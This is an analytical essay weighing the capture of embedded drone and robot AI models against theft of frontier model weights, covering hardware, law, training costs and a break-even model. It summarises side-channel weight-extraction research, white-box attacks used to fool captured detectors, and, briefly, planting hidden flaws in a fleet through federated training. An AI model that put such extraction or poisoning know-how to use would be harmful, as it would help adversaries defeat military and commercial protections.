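# How much captured embedded AI models matter compared with stolen frontier model weights

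## Embedded models, frontier models and the two kinds of loss

An embedded model is a neural network that runs on a computer inside a machine such as a car, a warehouse robot or an attack drone. It is built for one task, such as spotting vehicles in camera images, and is usually small. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best capability of its time, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and it normally runs in data centres. Outsiders may recover an embedded model from a crashed drone, or copy a frontier model by breaking into an AI company's systems.

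People disagree about how much the capture of embedded models matters compared with the theft of frontier model weights. Armies lose drones all the time, and the enemy collects the wreckage. Theft of a frontier model would be rare, since few copies exist and their owners guard them, but the thief could use it for almost any work that people do on a computer. A captured embedded model has narrower uses, and the comparison depends a lot on how narrow they are.

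In the Lieber Institute essay *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), the military-law researcher Samuel White argues that capture matters because a captor can retrain a captured model on new data, adapt it to other surroundings, or put it into a very different weapon, none of which is possible with a captured tank. On this view, the captor gains years of the enemy's experience, stored in the model's weights. White names no army that has done this. He also acknowledges the main objection, which is that many military systems rely on cloud-hosted models and constantly updated data, so the captured hardware may hold only a fraction of the capability. A seized server could therefore yield more than a large number of captured drones.

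### Weights

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights by starting from roughly random values and adjusting them over many examples until the output is right often enough.

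The weights and the architecture (the plan of which layers follow which) are enough to run the network. Both are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The copy works exactly as well, and the owner has no way to take it back. The thief also avoids paying for training, which made up most of the model's cost.

### From camera frame to steering command

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes one onboard system, which the Swedish company tested over snow at Karlskoga. A small detector from the widely used YOLO family of networks lists the objects in each camera frame, with each object's type, its position in the picture and a confidence score. The software uses geometry to convert that position into one on the ground, then tracks it from frame to frame so that the drone does not lose a vehicle that disappears behind trees. A scoring rule picks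 one target when there are several, and a controller works out the steering commands that bring the drone towards it.

Scaleout reports a delay of about 30 milliseconds for the detection step, during which the drone, flying at 20 metres a second, travels about 60 centimetres. Sending each frame to a distant data centre would add to the delay, and jamming could cut the link. The model therefore runs on board, so an enemy who recovers the drone can also obtain the model.

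As Scaleout describes the chain, only the detector is a neural network. The rest is geometry, rules and a standard feedback formula. Someone who recovered the weights would have the detector but would still need to recover or rewrite everything else. Scaleout writes, "Autonomy, in practice, is not a model. It is a system." A self-driving car follows the same general pattern, with more cameras, more kinds of object to detect and brakes to control. Other machines use networks for more of the work. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) mentions a swarm of tiny drones in which a network handles the control itself, with only about 27,000 multiplications per pass.

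Such a model has narrow abilities. The Swedish system had three target types: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. A detector with three categories cannot identify a fourth kind of object, and will either miss it or mistake it for one of the three. It also cannot answer questions, write code or reconsider the mission.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found that most drones with machine vision could stay locked on a target through jamming but still relied on people to choose the target and to retrain the model for new surroundings. Even staying locked on can fail. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

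That picture is now dated. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Ukrainian specialists took apart intercepted Russian V2U drones and found that they had no components for operator control but had enough computing power to run perception and decision software. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat.

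In Sweden, too, a drone running Scaleout's software chose its own target in a January 2026 test. People had set the mission and its limits, though, and according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells a TechRadar story, they kept a pilot on standby and a live connection throughout. (Scaleout's own article opens with a drone that has no network connection.) A narrow model can find a vehicle, choose it and steer into it without a pilot, and still be useless for anything else.

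### What fits on board

The Jetson, a small module from the chip company Nvidia, is a common onboard computer. The Swedish drone carried one, and Stepanenko reports another in a Russian swarm drone. Nvidia lists the Orin line of Jetsons with 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 7 to 75 watts; the smaller modules measure about 7 by 4.5 centimetres. Jetson prices rose sharply in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*.

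The table combines NVIDIA's specifications with Notebookcheck's prices, which are per module in orders of 1,000 or more. The last column shows how many weights would fill the memory at two bytes each. Fewer would fit in practice because the operating system and camera images also need memory, but makers can store each weight in one byte or less with some loss of accuracy.

| Module | Memory | Power | Old price | Price since July 2026 | Weights that would fill the memory |
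|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 7–25 W | $199 | $349 | 2 billion |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 7–25 W | $299 | $399 | 4 billion |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 10–40 W | $599 | $999 | 8 billion |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 15–60 W | $1,599 | $2,999 | 32 billion |

The palm-sized drones in the nano-drone paper rank below all of these. They weigh a few tens of grams and have a few megabytes of memory.

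The modules are on general sale. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* explains that they ship without software and that the maker of the finished product loads its own. The board in the wreck is therefore worth a few hundred dollars to a finder, and anything of real interest would be in the software the maker loaded.

Frontier models are far larger. Their developers seldom publish the number of weights, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That would fill the memory of more than thirty of the largest Orin modules, or 250 of the 8-gigabyte ones. Such a model needs racks of data-centre processors. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) puts the power draw of each processor at 300 to 380 watts or more, against 5 to 25 watts for an edge board (a small computer of the onboard kind). A thief with frontier weights therefore has to own or rent data-centre hardware to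 run the model, whereas someone who finds a drone already has a computer that runs its model, if the computer survived the crash.

The bigger difference is breadth. One set of frontier weights can translate a contract, write software, interpret a photograph and look for security holes in a network. The user switches tasks by typing a different instruction, so a thief does not have to decide beforehand what to use the model for.

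*Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, found that current general language and vision models need more processing power than light drones can carry. It also found that even shrunken versions have trouble reacting fast enough for real-time flight.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small language models on mission decisions. All four of the ready-made decision models did well on the benchmark, with the best scoring 77.65%, but three of them produced no answers when run on an actual drone computer. Each failed for a different reason, and model size would not have predicted any of the failures, so they look more like engineering problems than a fundamental limit.

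Nvidia's next small module, the Orin Nano 2, goes on sale in the first half of 2027. *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the module will do more calculations per second on less power but will still have 8 gigabytes of memory, so broader ability on a board like this will have to come mostly from better small models.

### What a finder can gain

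The value of a captured model depends on its marginal gain and its useful life. Marginal gain is what the finder can do with the model beyond what they could already do. For example, if an army's own detector finds 80 of every 100 vehicles and a captured one finds 85 (invented figures), the gain is five vehicles per hundred. Useful life is the time until retraining, replacement or a free equivalent removes that gain. Both matter, because a large gain that lasts a week may be worth less than a small one that lasts a year.

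The most obvious use of a captured model is to run it or adapt it. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives a commercial motive for theft, which is that models cost a lot to develop, so a thief may sell one or use it. White's retraining argument also concerns reuse. But free alternatives reduce a captured model's value most when the finder wants to reuse it, because anyone can download a YOLO detector and train it. The finder may still lack the training pictures, such as several thousand views of one missile launcher in snow, and the captured weights carry the result of training on them. They might save months for a state without its own archive of such pictures, but a state that has one gains little.

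A countermeasure is a paint scheme, decoy, signal or tactic that makes an embedded model fail. Isakov and colleagues note that misleading inputs are significantly easier to find for someone who has the model. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to a picture shifts the output, which is called a white-box attack. Without them, the attacker can design the input on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one, which is called a transfer attack. The marginal gain from capturing the model is how much better the white-box attack works than the transfer attack. The model's quality hardly matters for this purpose, and a mediocre detector that the enemy has put on thousands of drones is more useful to capture than an excellent one that isn't deployed.

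A captured machine can also reveal information about its owner. A detector's list of categories shows which targets the owner cares about, and its scoring rule shows how the owner ranks them. Tests on the recovered model would show where it fails. Isakov and colleagues add that an attacker may learn something about the training data, such as whether it included a particular picture. But much of the best intelligence is probably in ordinary files stored next to the weights, which a finder can read without understanding neural networks. Scaleout's drone, for example, keeps a database of everything it has detected, and Stepanenko cites Russian experts who say that the Tyuvik attack drone navigates with pre-loaded maps.

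Finally, the finder can supply the model to an ally, a client militia or a buyer. Copying it costs nothing, and the recipient may well gain more from it than the finder, because a group with no engineers starts from less. But such a group also has more to make up, since the weights come without the airframe, the camera calibration or the rest of the chain.

A captor loses these gains at different times. When the owner retrains the fleet's detector, a countermeasure built on the old weights may stop working that day. The captor can still reuse the captured copy, which recognises whatever it recognised before. But Scaleout warns that a fixed detector gets worse in the field as camouflage, terrain and target types change, and this applies to a captor as much as to the owner.

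Stolen frontier weights offer the same kinds of gain, but reuse is by far the largest. Their advantage also fades. Dotson quotes Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, as saying that small and medium frontier models now match the accuracy of last year's largest. Talla sells the boards those small models run on, so his claim warrants some caution. If he is roughly right, a thief's lead over everyone else shrinks a lot within about a year, although the stolen model remains as capable as before.

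### One model, many machines

A manufacturer that trains a good detector has a strong reason to install it on all its drones. One captured drone can then expose the whole fleet until the next update reaches the remaining drones.

DRONELIFE (2025) reported that Auterion was shipping more than 33,000 of its Skynode drone computers to Ukraine and expected to pass 50,000 worldwide within six months, all able to run the same swarm software. A single piece of software could therefore reach tens of thousands of drones, though they may not all run the same detector. A fix could be sent through the same channel. Scaleout also offers to push an updated model to a single drone or to entire swarms without manual work.

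The units in a fleet need not all run the same model. Scaleout advertises its product with the line "One model doesn't fit the fleet" and has units retrain on the data they collect. If the versions drift apart, a countermeasure tuned to one may fail against the others. But Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* also has ground stations merge what the units have learned into a common model and send it back to every unit, so the versions become uniform again with each cycle.

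Isakov and colleagues point to attacks on this kind of shared training in which someone who controls one device uses the merging to plant a hidden flaw in all the others. If a captor kept a unit connected and the network still trusted it, the captor could in principle change the fleet's model as well as read it.

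## Arguments and estimates: what a captured model is worth

In his Lieber Institute essay, Samuel White suggests that a model's military value "may increase exponentially after capture", and that with enough retraining it may become a capability its first owner never had. He describes the experience stored in the weights as thousands or even millions of operational decisions in mathematical form.

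Some of this is persuasive. A detector that picks out a missile launcher in snow does contain experience that no engineer could write down as rules. But "operational decisions" overstates what the models on most drones have learned, which is only to recognize objects such as launchers. In Scaleout's system, ordinary rules determine the target and people set the mission, so someone who recovered only the detector would learn little about how its owner fights.

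A captor improves a captured detector with its own pictures, engineers and computers, which could improve a free detector too, so the only gain from retraining the captured one is its head start over the free one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the captor has 2,000 pictures of the vehicles it wants to find. After retraining on them, a free detector finds 78 of every 100 vehicles and the captured one finds 84. With 50,000 pictures, both might find 90. A captor with no pictures can't retrain either model and has to run the captured one as it is. Retraining a captured model instead of a free one therefore helps most when the captor has some pictures but not many.

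An army trains its attack drones to find the enemy's equipment, so a captor who recovers the detector gets a model that is good at finding the captor's own launchers and radar vehicles. That makes it the right model for learning how to hide from the drone, but nearly useless for striking back unless both sides field the same types, as Russia and Ukraine do with much of their Soviet-designed equipment.

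White also asks whether a heavily retrained model legally counts as a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review new weapons before using them. If a retrained model counts as new, the original owner's review may offer little guidance, and a state that takes the duty seriously would spend part of the model's useful life reviewing it.

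His main qualification, that the captured platform may hold only a fraction of the capability, applies to some drones more than others. If a drone depends on a server, most of its capability stays on the server. The Russian V2U had no components for operator control, so it had to carry everything it needed to navigate and choose a target. As armies build drones that can fly through jamming, they put more of the capability on the drone itself, where an enemy can capture it.

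### What does not come with the object

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, give a strong reason to doubt that having a weapon leads to having the capability. They argue that imitation is cheaper than invention only under two conditions. The imitator must already have the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge to use what it obtains, which they call absorptive capacity. The know-how must also be easy to transfer. Both conditions held a century ago, when Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship within three to five years, partly by adapting skills from its civilian industry.

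China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much worse. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. When the Gillis wrote, 20 years into the programme, the resulting J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 and lacked a suitable engine, although China had spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. They estimated that all this copying had cut the price of each aircraft by only 14 to 20%. Even the United States would have had to pay about $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it.

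This is because much of the knowledge behind such an aircraft is tacit, meaning that it exists in people's experience and in the habits of organisations. The Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The other obstacle is a lack of absorptive capacity. Spies told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

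Neural networks fit this argument badly. In the Gillis' cases, the thief had drawings or a wreck and still had to manufacture something, whereas weights are the finished product. Stealing them is more like flying off with an F-22 and being able to duplicate it for free. Weights are also a strange exception to Carter's rule, since they are tacit skill in written form. Nobody can read a detector's weights and explain how to recognise a launcher, but anyone who copies the file can use it to recognise one. White's point about captured experience is strongest here.

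The captor still lacks the pictures the model was trained on, so it cannot easily produce the next version. A detector tuned to one camera at one height may do worse with another lens. The Gillis stress that software works only if it fits its hardware perfectly, and they trace much of the delay in modern weapons to software. The captor also lacks the owner's routine of collecting new data, retraining and sending out updates, so it has only one version of a model that the owner keeps changing.

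How much this matters depends on the complexity of the weapon. The Gillis count 5.6 million lines of code in the F-35 and about 300,000 components in a modern combat aircraft. A cheap attack drone runs a detector from a publicly available model family on a board that costs a few hundred dollars, and a captor who has the whole drone also has the matching camera. A competent engineering team could probably get that detector working. A large autonomous combat aircraft would be much closer to the F-22 case, and the Gillis expected imitation to become harder as autonomy added complexity. They left open whether new production methods would change the pattern.

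Their argument hardly applies to countermeasures. They note that a country can cancel an enemy's advantage with a counter-system without learning to build the original. Someone who wants to fool a captured detector needs to run it on a desk and measure its mistakes, which takes a few engineers but not an aircraft industry.

Running stolen frontier weights takes more resources than running a captured embedded model, because the thief has to find data-centre processors, electricity and people who can keep them running. But the software for running large models is public, since users of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) need it too. The inputs are also mostly text and ordinary images, so the thief doesn't have to match a particular lens.

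A stolen frontier model can also help supply the know-how its thief lacks. It can write software and explain unfamiliar engineering, which stolen aircraft drawings cannot do. In 2019 the Gillis judged that AI could only complement human creativity in weapons design. Models have improved so much since then that this is no longer safe to assume, and if AI does start to replace scarce know-how, frontier models will do so long before a three-category detector does. The thief still lacks the training recipe and the team, so it cannot make the model's successor. The limits-of-imitation argument therefore still applies to frontier weights, but only to how long the advantage lasts.

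### Training compute and replacement cost

The cost of training a substitute gives another measure of worth. Researchers count training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

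The estimates assume a chip that peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, with ordinary training achieving 15 to 35% of that peak. At the midpoint of each range, a dollar buys about 400 quadrillion (4 × 10^17) operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists training compute for robot manipulation models and frontier models. The robot models stand in for driving models here because carmakers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch's list has no small vehicle detector, so the figure for one is a rough estimate. If the detector needs 10 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to train on it, and the developer runs through 100,000 pictures 300 times, training takes about 10^18 operations.

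| Model | Training operations | Compute cost at mid-range prices |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector (rough calculation) | 10^18 | $2.50 |
| QT-Opt, robot grasping, 2018 | 1.4 × 10^19 | $35 |
| π0.5, household robot tasks, 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | $150,000 |
| GR00T-N1.5, humanoid robots, 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | $1.5 million |
| Grok 4, frontier model, 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The extremes of Denain and Wu's assumptions would put the cost of Grok 4 between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's own cost estimates, which spread the price of the hardware over its life instead of assuming rental. In those estimates, the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small training runs use chips less efficiently, but a detector that cost ten times as much as the table shows would still cost only $25.

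Epoch finds that the largest robot manipulation models typically use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts most frontier robot models at 5 to 14 billion weights, against trillions for the largest language models. At two bytes a weight, that is 10 to 28 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of the larger Jetson modules. Someone who captured a single robot could therefore get a model with a million dollars' worth of training.

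A frontier developer spends much more than the cost of one training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models accounted for only 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and estimates that it spent another $2.7 billion running models for customers. The total of $6.8 billion is reasonably close to the $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's leaked prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*).

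A thief wouldn't save all of that. Denain and Wu point out that a follower who knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments, and MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year, though it had help. Anthropic reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If a rival can get much of a model's ability this way, stealing the weights is worth less.

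Replacement cost is an even worse guide to the worth of a detector. Grok 4 took about 500 million times as much compute to train as the detector in the table, but the detector's main expense was its data. People had to photograph the launchers, often from a drone that the enemy was trying to shoot down, and then label the pictures.

### Legal thresholds

Several AI laws use training compute to decide which models face stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires cybersecurity protection for such models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its main duties, which include publishing how the company secures unreleased weights, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

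GR00T-N1.5 is below the European compute threshold by a factor of about 17 and below the Californian one by a factor of about 170. The small detector is millions of times below both. The EU Act also excludes AI systems that states use solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a drone detector of any size. Arms-export rules list items by military function, so they can cover a weapon's guidance software however little compute went into it. But they only control what the owner ships abroad, so they don't stop an enemy from recovering the software from a wrecked weapon. White reads the law of armed conflict as generally allowing an enemy who captures the weapon to extract and study the model too.

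*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that compute thresholds wrongly treat the quantity of compute as a measure of capability, and that the focus on thresholds and on withholding weights has drawn attention away from national-security risks other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The criticism is persuasive for countermeasures, where a model that cost a few dollars to train can matter to a whole fleet. Compute is still a rough but helpful guide to a model's breadth of use, so laws meant for general-purpose models have some reason to use it.

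Some robot models will eventually cross the thresholds. Epoch AI's fitted trend for leading manipulation models rose a little more than fourfold in the year to August 2025, to 2.3 × 10^24 operations. One more year at that pace would bring it to 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute has grown even faster, at roughly fivefold a year, and projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

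### A break-even estimate

A simple formula for the expected gain in a year makes it possible to weigh frequent captures against rare thefts:

*E = n × p × g × T*

Here *n* is the number of losses or attempts per year, *p* is the chance that the finder or thief obtains usable weights, *g* is the marginal gain per month, and *T* is the useful life in months.

For embedded models, *n* has to count distinct model versions, because once the captor has one readable copy of the weights, more copies of the same file add nothing. Extra wrecks do raise *p*. If the captor had an independent 2% chance of extracting the weights from each wreck, a hundred wrecks would give an 87% chance of at least one success. But the chances may not be independent, because encryption that defeats the captor on one drone will probably do so on all the others with the same design.

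In an illustrative case, the captor obtains twelve readable versions a year, each useful for one month. Because they are readable, *p* is 1 and *E* is 12*g*. If there is one serious attempt a year to steal the frontier model, with a 5% chance of success and six months of use, *E* is 1 × 0.05 × 6 × *g*, or 0.3*g*. The monthly gain *g* differs between the two cases, and frontier theft is worth more if its *g* is over 40 times as large (12 ÷ 0.3).

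The twelve versions and the 5% are assumptions with no data behind them. The six-month figure has a little support from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Embedded models | Frontier model | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12*g* | 0.3*g* | 40 |
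| Captor can read only one version in ten | 1.2*g* | 0.3*g* | 4 |
| Each version stays useful for only a week | 3*g* | 0.3*g* | 10 |
| Captor reads the models of five separate fleets | 60*g* | 0.3*g* | 200 |
| 1% chance of frontier theft | 12*g* | 0.06*g* | 200 |
| 20% chance of frontier theft | 12*g* | 1.2*g* | 10 |
| Stolen frontier model useful for three months | 12*g* | 0.15*g* | 80 |
| Stolen frontier model useful for a year | 12*g* | 0.6*g* | 20 |

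If the frontier gain is 100 times the embedded gain, frontier theft matters more in the base case. Embedded models matter more if the chance of theft falls below 2% or the stolen model's useful life falls below 2.4 months. If the frontier gain is only 10 times the embedded gain, embedded models matter more until the chance of theft passes 20%.

The base case uses a high estimate of what captured embedded models are worth. If each update makes the previous version useless, a captor can get at most twelve months of use from one fleet in a year, however many versions it recovers. Reaching twelve would require recovering each version on the day of its release and exploiting it immediately. If that work takes three weeks and the owner updates monthly, only about a week of use of each version remains. If the owner updates once a year, the same delay leaves more than eleven months. Adding fleets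 raises the total, but each fleet is then a smaller part of the threat, so *g* should fall for each one.

The result then depends on *g*, which is the hardest number to estimate. If a countermeasure built from the captured weights saves one vehicle a month, and the vehicle is worth $3 million (again an invented figure), a frontier thief in the base case would have to gain more than $120 million a month for the theft to matter more. If the countermeasure saves ten vehicles a month, the threshold is $1.2 billion a month. For comparison, Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, or about $380 million a month, which is between the two thresholds.

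Revenue is an imperfect measure of a model's worth. Customers presumably get more from a model than they pay for it, and a state that used one to break into foreign networks would gain something that no company sells. But a thief can also rent a released frontier model for a modest fee, just as a captor can download a free detector. The gain from theft is what renting doesn't provide: use without refusals or monitoring, freedom to retrain the model, access that the developer can't cut off, and models that the developer hasn't released. That gain may be close to zero for a group that only wants help with ordinary programming, but it would be much larger for a state planning cyberattacks that the developer would block.

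The formula also treats a 5% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. A government may reasonably give more weight to the rare loss, particularly if it could do irreparable damage. An army that loses vehicles to the same drone every week may care more about the regular losses.

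## Laboratory attempts to recover weights from devices

In the break-even formula, *p* is the chance that a captor recovers usable weights from a wreck. It depends mostly on how the maker stored the model.

If the model is stored on the machine as an ordinary file, the captor can copy it. If the maker encrypted the file, the copy is useless without the key, but the machine has to decrypt the weights before running them, so a readable copy may appear in its memory. If the maker protected the memory too, the captor has to infer the weights from a side channel, which is a physical trace of computation such as power use or radio emission.

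Unprotected model files are common on phones. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on models in small devices, describes a 2019 survey that found 211 models in 16,500 Android apps. Developers had encrypted only 19.2% of the models. A later survey of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models, depending on the store, had no protection.

Encryption also gives a model only limited protection. Nayan and colleagues explain that attackers who can read a device's memory expect to find an unencrypted copy of the weights there eventually, however well the maker encrypted the file. One defence is to run the model in an isolated part of the processor that other software can't read. Recovering weights from a wreck also depends on whether the computer still starts and whether the key is on board. A car has to start without anyone typing in a key for its vision model, so it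 must carry the key or fetch it over a network. An army could load the key into a drone just before launch and store it so that it is lost when the power fails.

Most laboratory work assumes that the maker has blocked access to both the files and the memory. Of the 25 attack studies that Nayan and colleagues list, 14 use side channels or similar leaks inside the device, and only four start by taking model files out of an app. These counts are little guide to how models usually leak, because copying an unprotected file gives researchers little to study, while *p* for a well-protected machine is an open question. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) gives the usual justification, that someone with physical access can still collect signals from the processor when the memory is secure. Side-channel attacks are harder to reproduce. Nayan and colleagues reproduced three of the four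 file-based attacks but only two of the 14 that use side channels or similar leaks. Eleven of those 14 had no public code.

### Power analysis without noise

A chip's power use varies slightly with the number of bits that change inside it. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict how power use should vary across them for each possible value of a weight, then see which prediction best fits the measured power use. Cryptographers developed this method, called correlation power analysis, to recover secret keys.

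In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues tested the technique on complete, trained image classifiers. They simulated an attacker who knew the network's architecture and whose instrument picked up exactly the signal the theory predicts, with no noise. The table gives the number of recordings this attacker needed. Each recording covers one run of the cipher or network.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Recordings needed without noise |
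|---|---|---|---|
| Key of AES, a standard cipher | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | About 5,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | About 20,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference in results comes mainly from depth. Within VGG-11, 500 recordings were enough for a good approximation of the second layer, but the third layer took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, cost more than $5,000, and failed in the next-to-last layer. Depth would also hinder a captor trying to recover a modern YOLO detector, which has dozens of layers.

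The figures for the networks are for approximate copies. Even the copy of the smallest network still had some wrong weights after 150,000 recordings.

One cause is rounding. The simulated networks stored numbers in 16-bit floating-point form, which keeps only about three significant digits. If the chip has a running total of 512 and adds either 0.31 or 0.32, the result to three digits is still 512. Two neighbouring values of a weight can therefore produce the same total, and the same signal. Qaiss and colleagues found that this happened for about half of all inputs at the second weight in a sum, and for nearly all inputs towards the end of a long sum. A cipher doesn't have this problem, because it works on whole numbers or strings of bits and is designed so that a small change in the key scrambles everything after it.

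The other cause is that the data become less varied as they pass through the network. A classifier has to turn thousands of different pictures of ships into the single answer "ship", so it discards detail at each stage. In the deep layers, many values repeat or are always zero. The attacker can tell a right guess from a wrong one only when the inputs to a weight vary, and a weight whose input is always zero has no effect the attacker can measure. Real photographs worked much better than the random inputs that earlier researchers had used, presumably because they keep the values in the deep layers more varied.

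### Exact and approximate copies

*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims of model theft, fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity means that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, while accuracy means only that the copy does the job well. Neither aim requires every weight to be exactly right.

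In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, the copy made from 5,000 recordings matched the original's accuracy of about 84%, even though many of its weights were wrong. Accuracy dropped at 6,000 and 7,000 recordings because all the weights for one category had the wrong sign, but a few labelled pictures were enough to find and correct the error.

The copies work because the effects that hide a weight's exact value also make that exact value unimportant. If weights of 0.31 and 0.32 lead to the same total, the copy can use either. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the running totals matched the original again within a few additions. Many of the weights they could not recover in VGG-11 had inputs that were always zero, so those weights had no effect on the answer.

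An approximate copy is enough for most military purposes. Someone who wants to run a captured vehicle detector cares about how many vehicles it finds, and an approximate copy can also be used to design attacks on the original.

When the simulated attacker recovered only the early layers of a network and retrained the rest, it needed substantially fewer labelled pictures than if it had started from nothing. But a captor would rarely start from nothing, because the early layers of a free detector already pick out edges and textures.

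### BarraCUDA and the effect of noise

The best-known experiment on real drone-type hardware is *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023). It measured the radio emissions of two boards from Nvidia's Jetson family, which includes the Swedish drone's computer. From a network with millions of parameters, the paper reports recovering 9,564 from the first two layers on the older Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the newer Orin Nano.

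Recording took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one, followed by a day or two of processing. After that, each weight took five or six minutes to work out. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, but a thousand computers could finish in about four days. Horvath and colleagues therefore concluded that they lacked the means to extract a full model but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

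They assumed that the attacker could open a working device, place a probe inside it, record it running on many known inputs and practise on an identical board. The attacker also knew the architecture and could choose the inputs for the newer board. These assumptions are common. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a separate review covering only physical side channels, lists an identical practice device and a target without countermeasures among the assumptions behind all the attacks it examined.

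Some of this is easy for a captor, who can buy an identical board and may well recognise the architecture from a public family. It is harder to get a crashed computer running again and feed it chosen pictures, and the board has to run to produce any emissions. Nvidia responded to the findings by advising users to prevent physical access, but that advice is little help once a drone has come down behind enemy lines.

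The experiment also had two features that made the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The network's weights were random rather than trained. According to Qaiss and colleagues, each step also started from the true values of the earlier weights, so one wrong guess could not affect the next. Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers would not need more recordings, at least for 16-bit weights. The later simulation, three of whose authors had also worked on BarraCUDA, contradicts this.

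Qaiss and colleagues then used BarraCUDA to estimate a realistic level of noise. They simulated its set-up and raised the noise until the attack did about as well as the original, getting 86% of the first-layer weights right. Next they switched to a trained network and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. With the same noise and 12.24 million recordings, the attacker got 33.9% of the first layer right and 1.74% of the second, so the first layer alone needs well over ten million recordings. Even with about a fiftieth of the estimated noise, 800,000 recordings did not produce a working copy of the small classifier.

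The noise level is an indirect estimate, and better equipment might lower it. A bigger limitation is that Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point models. Embedded models often use 8-bit whole numbers instead, whose sums don't lose small differences to rounding in the same way. An 8-bit detector could be easier to recover than the simulation suggests, though nobody has shown by how much, and the loss of variety in deep layers would remain.

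### Other results on real chips

The measurements are improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small 8-bit network on an Orin Nano. They used roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, where they say BarraCUDA had needed millions, by combining the signals from many calculations that use the same weight. But the network had only two layers, and they still describe extracting a full model as challenging. They also note that some developers adapt a public model by training only a small set of added weights. A finder who recognised the public model would then need to recover only those additions.

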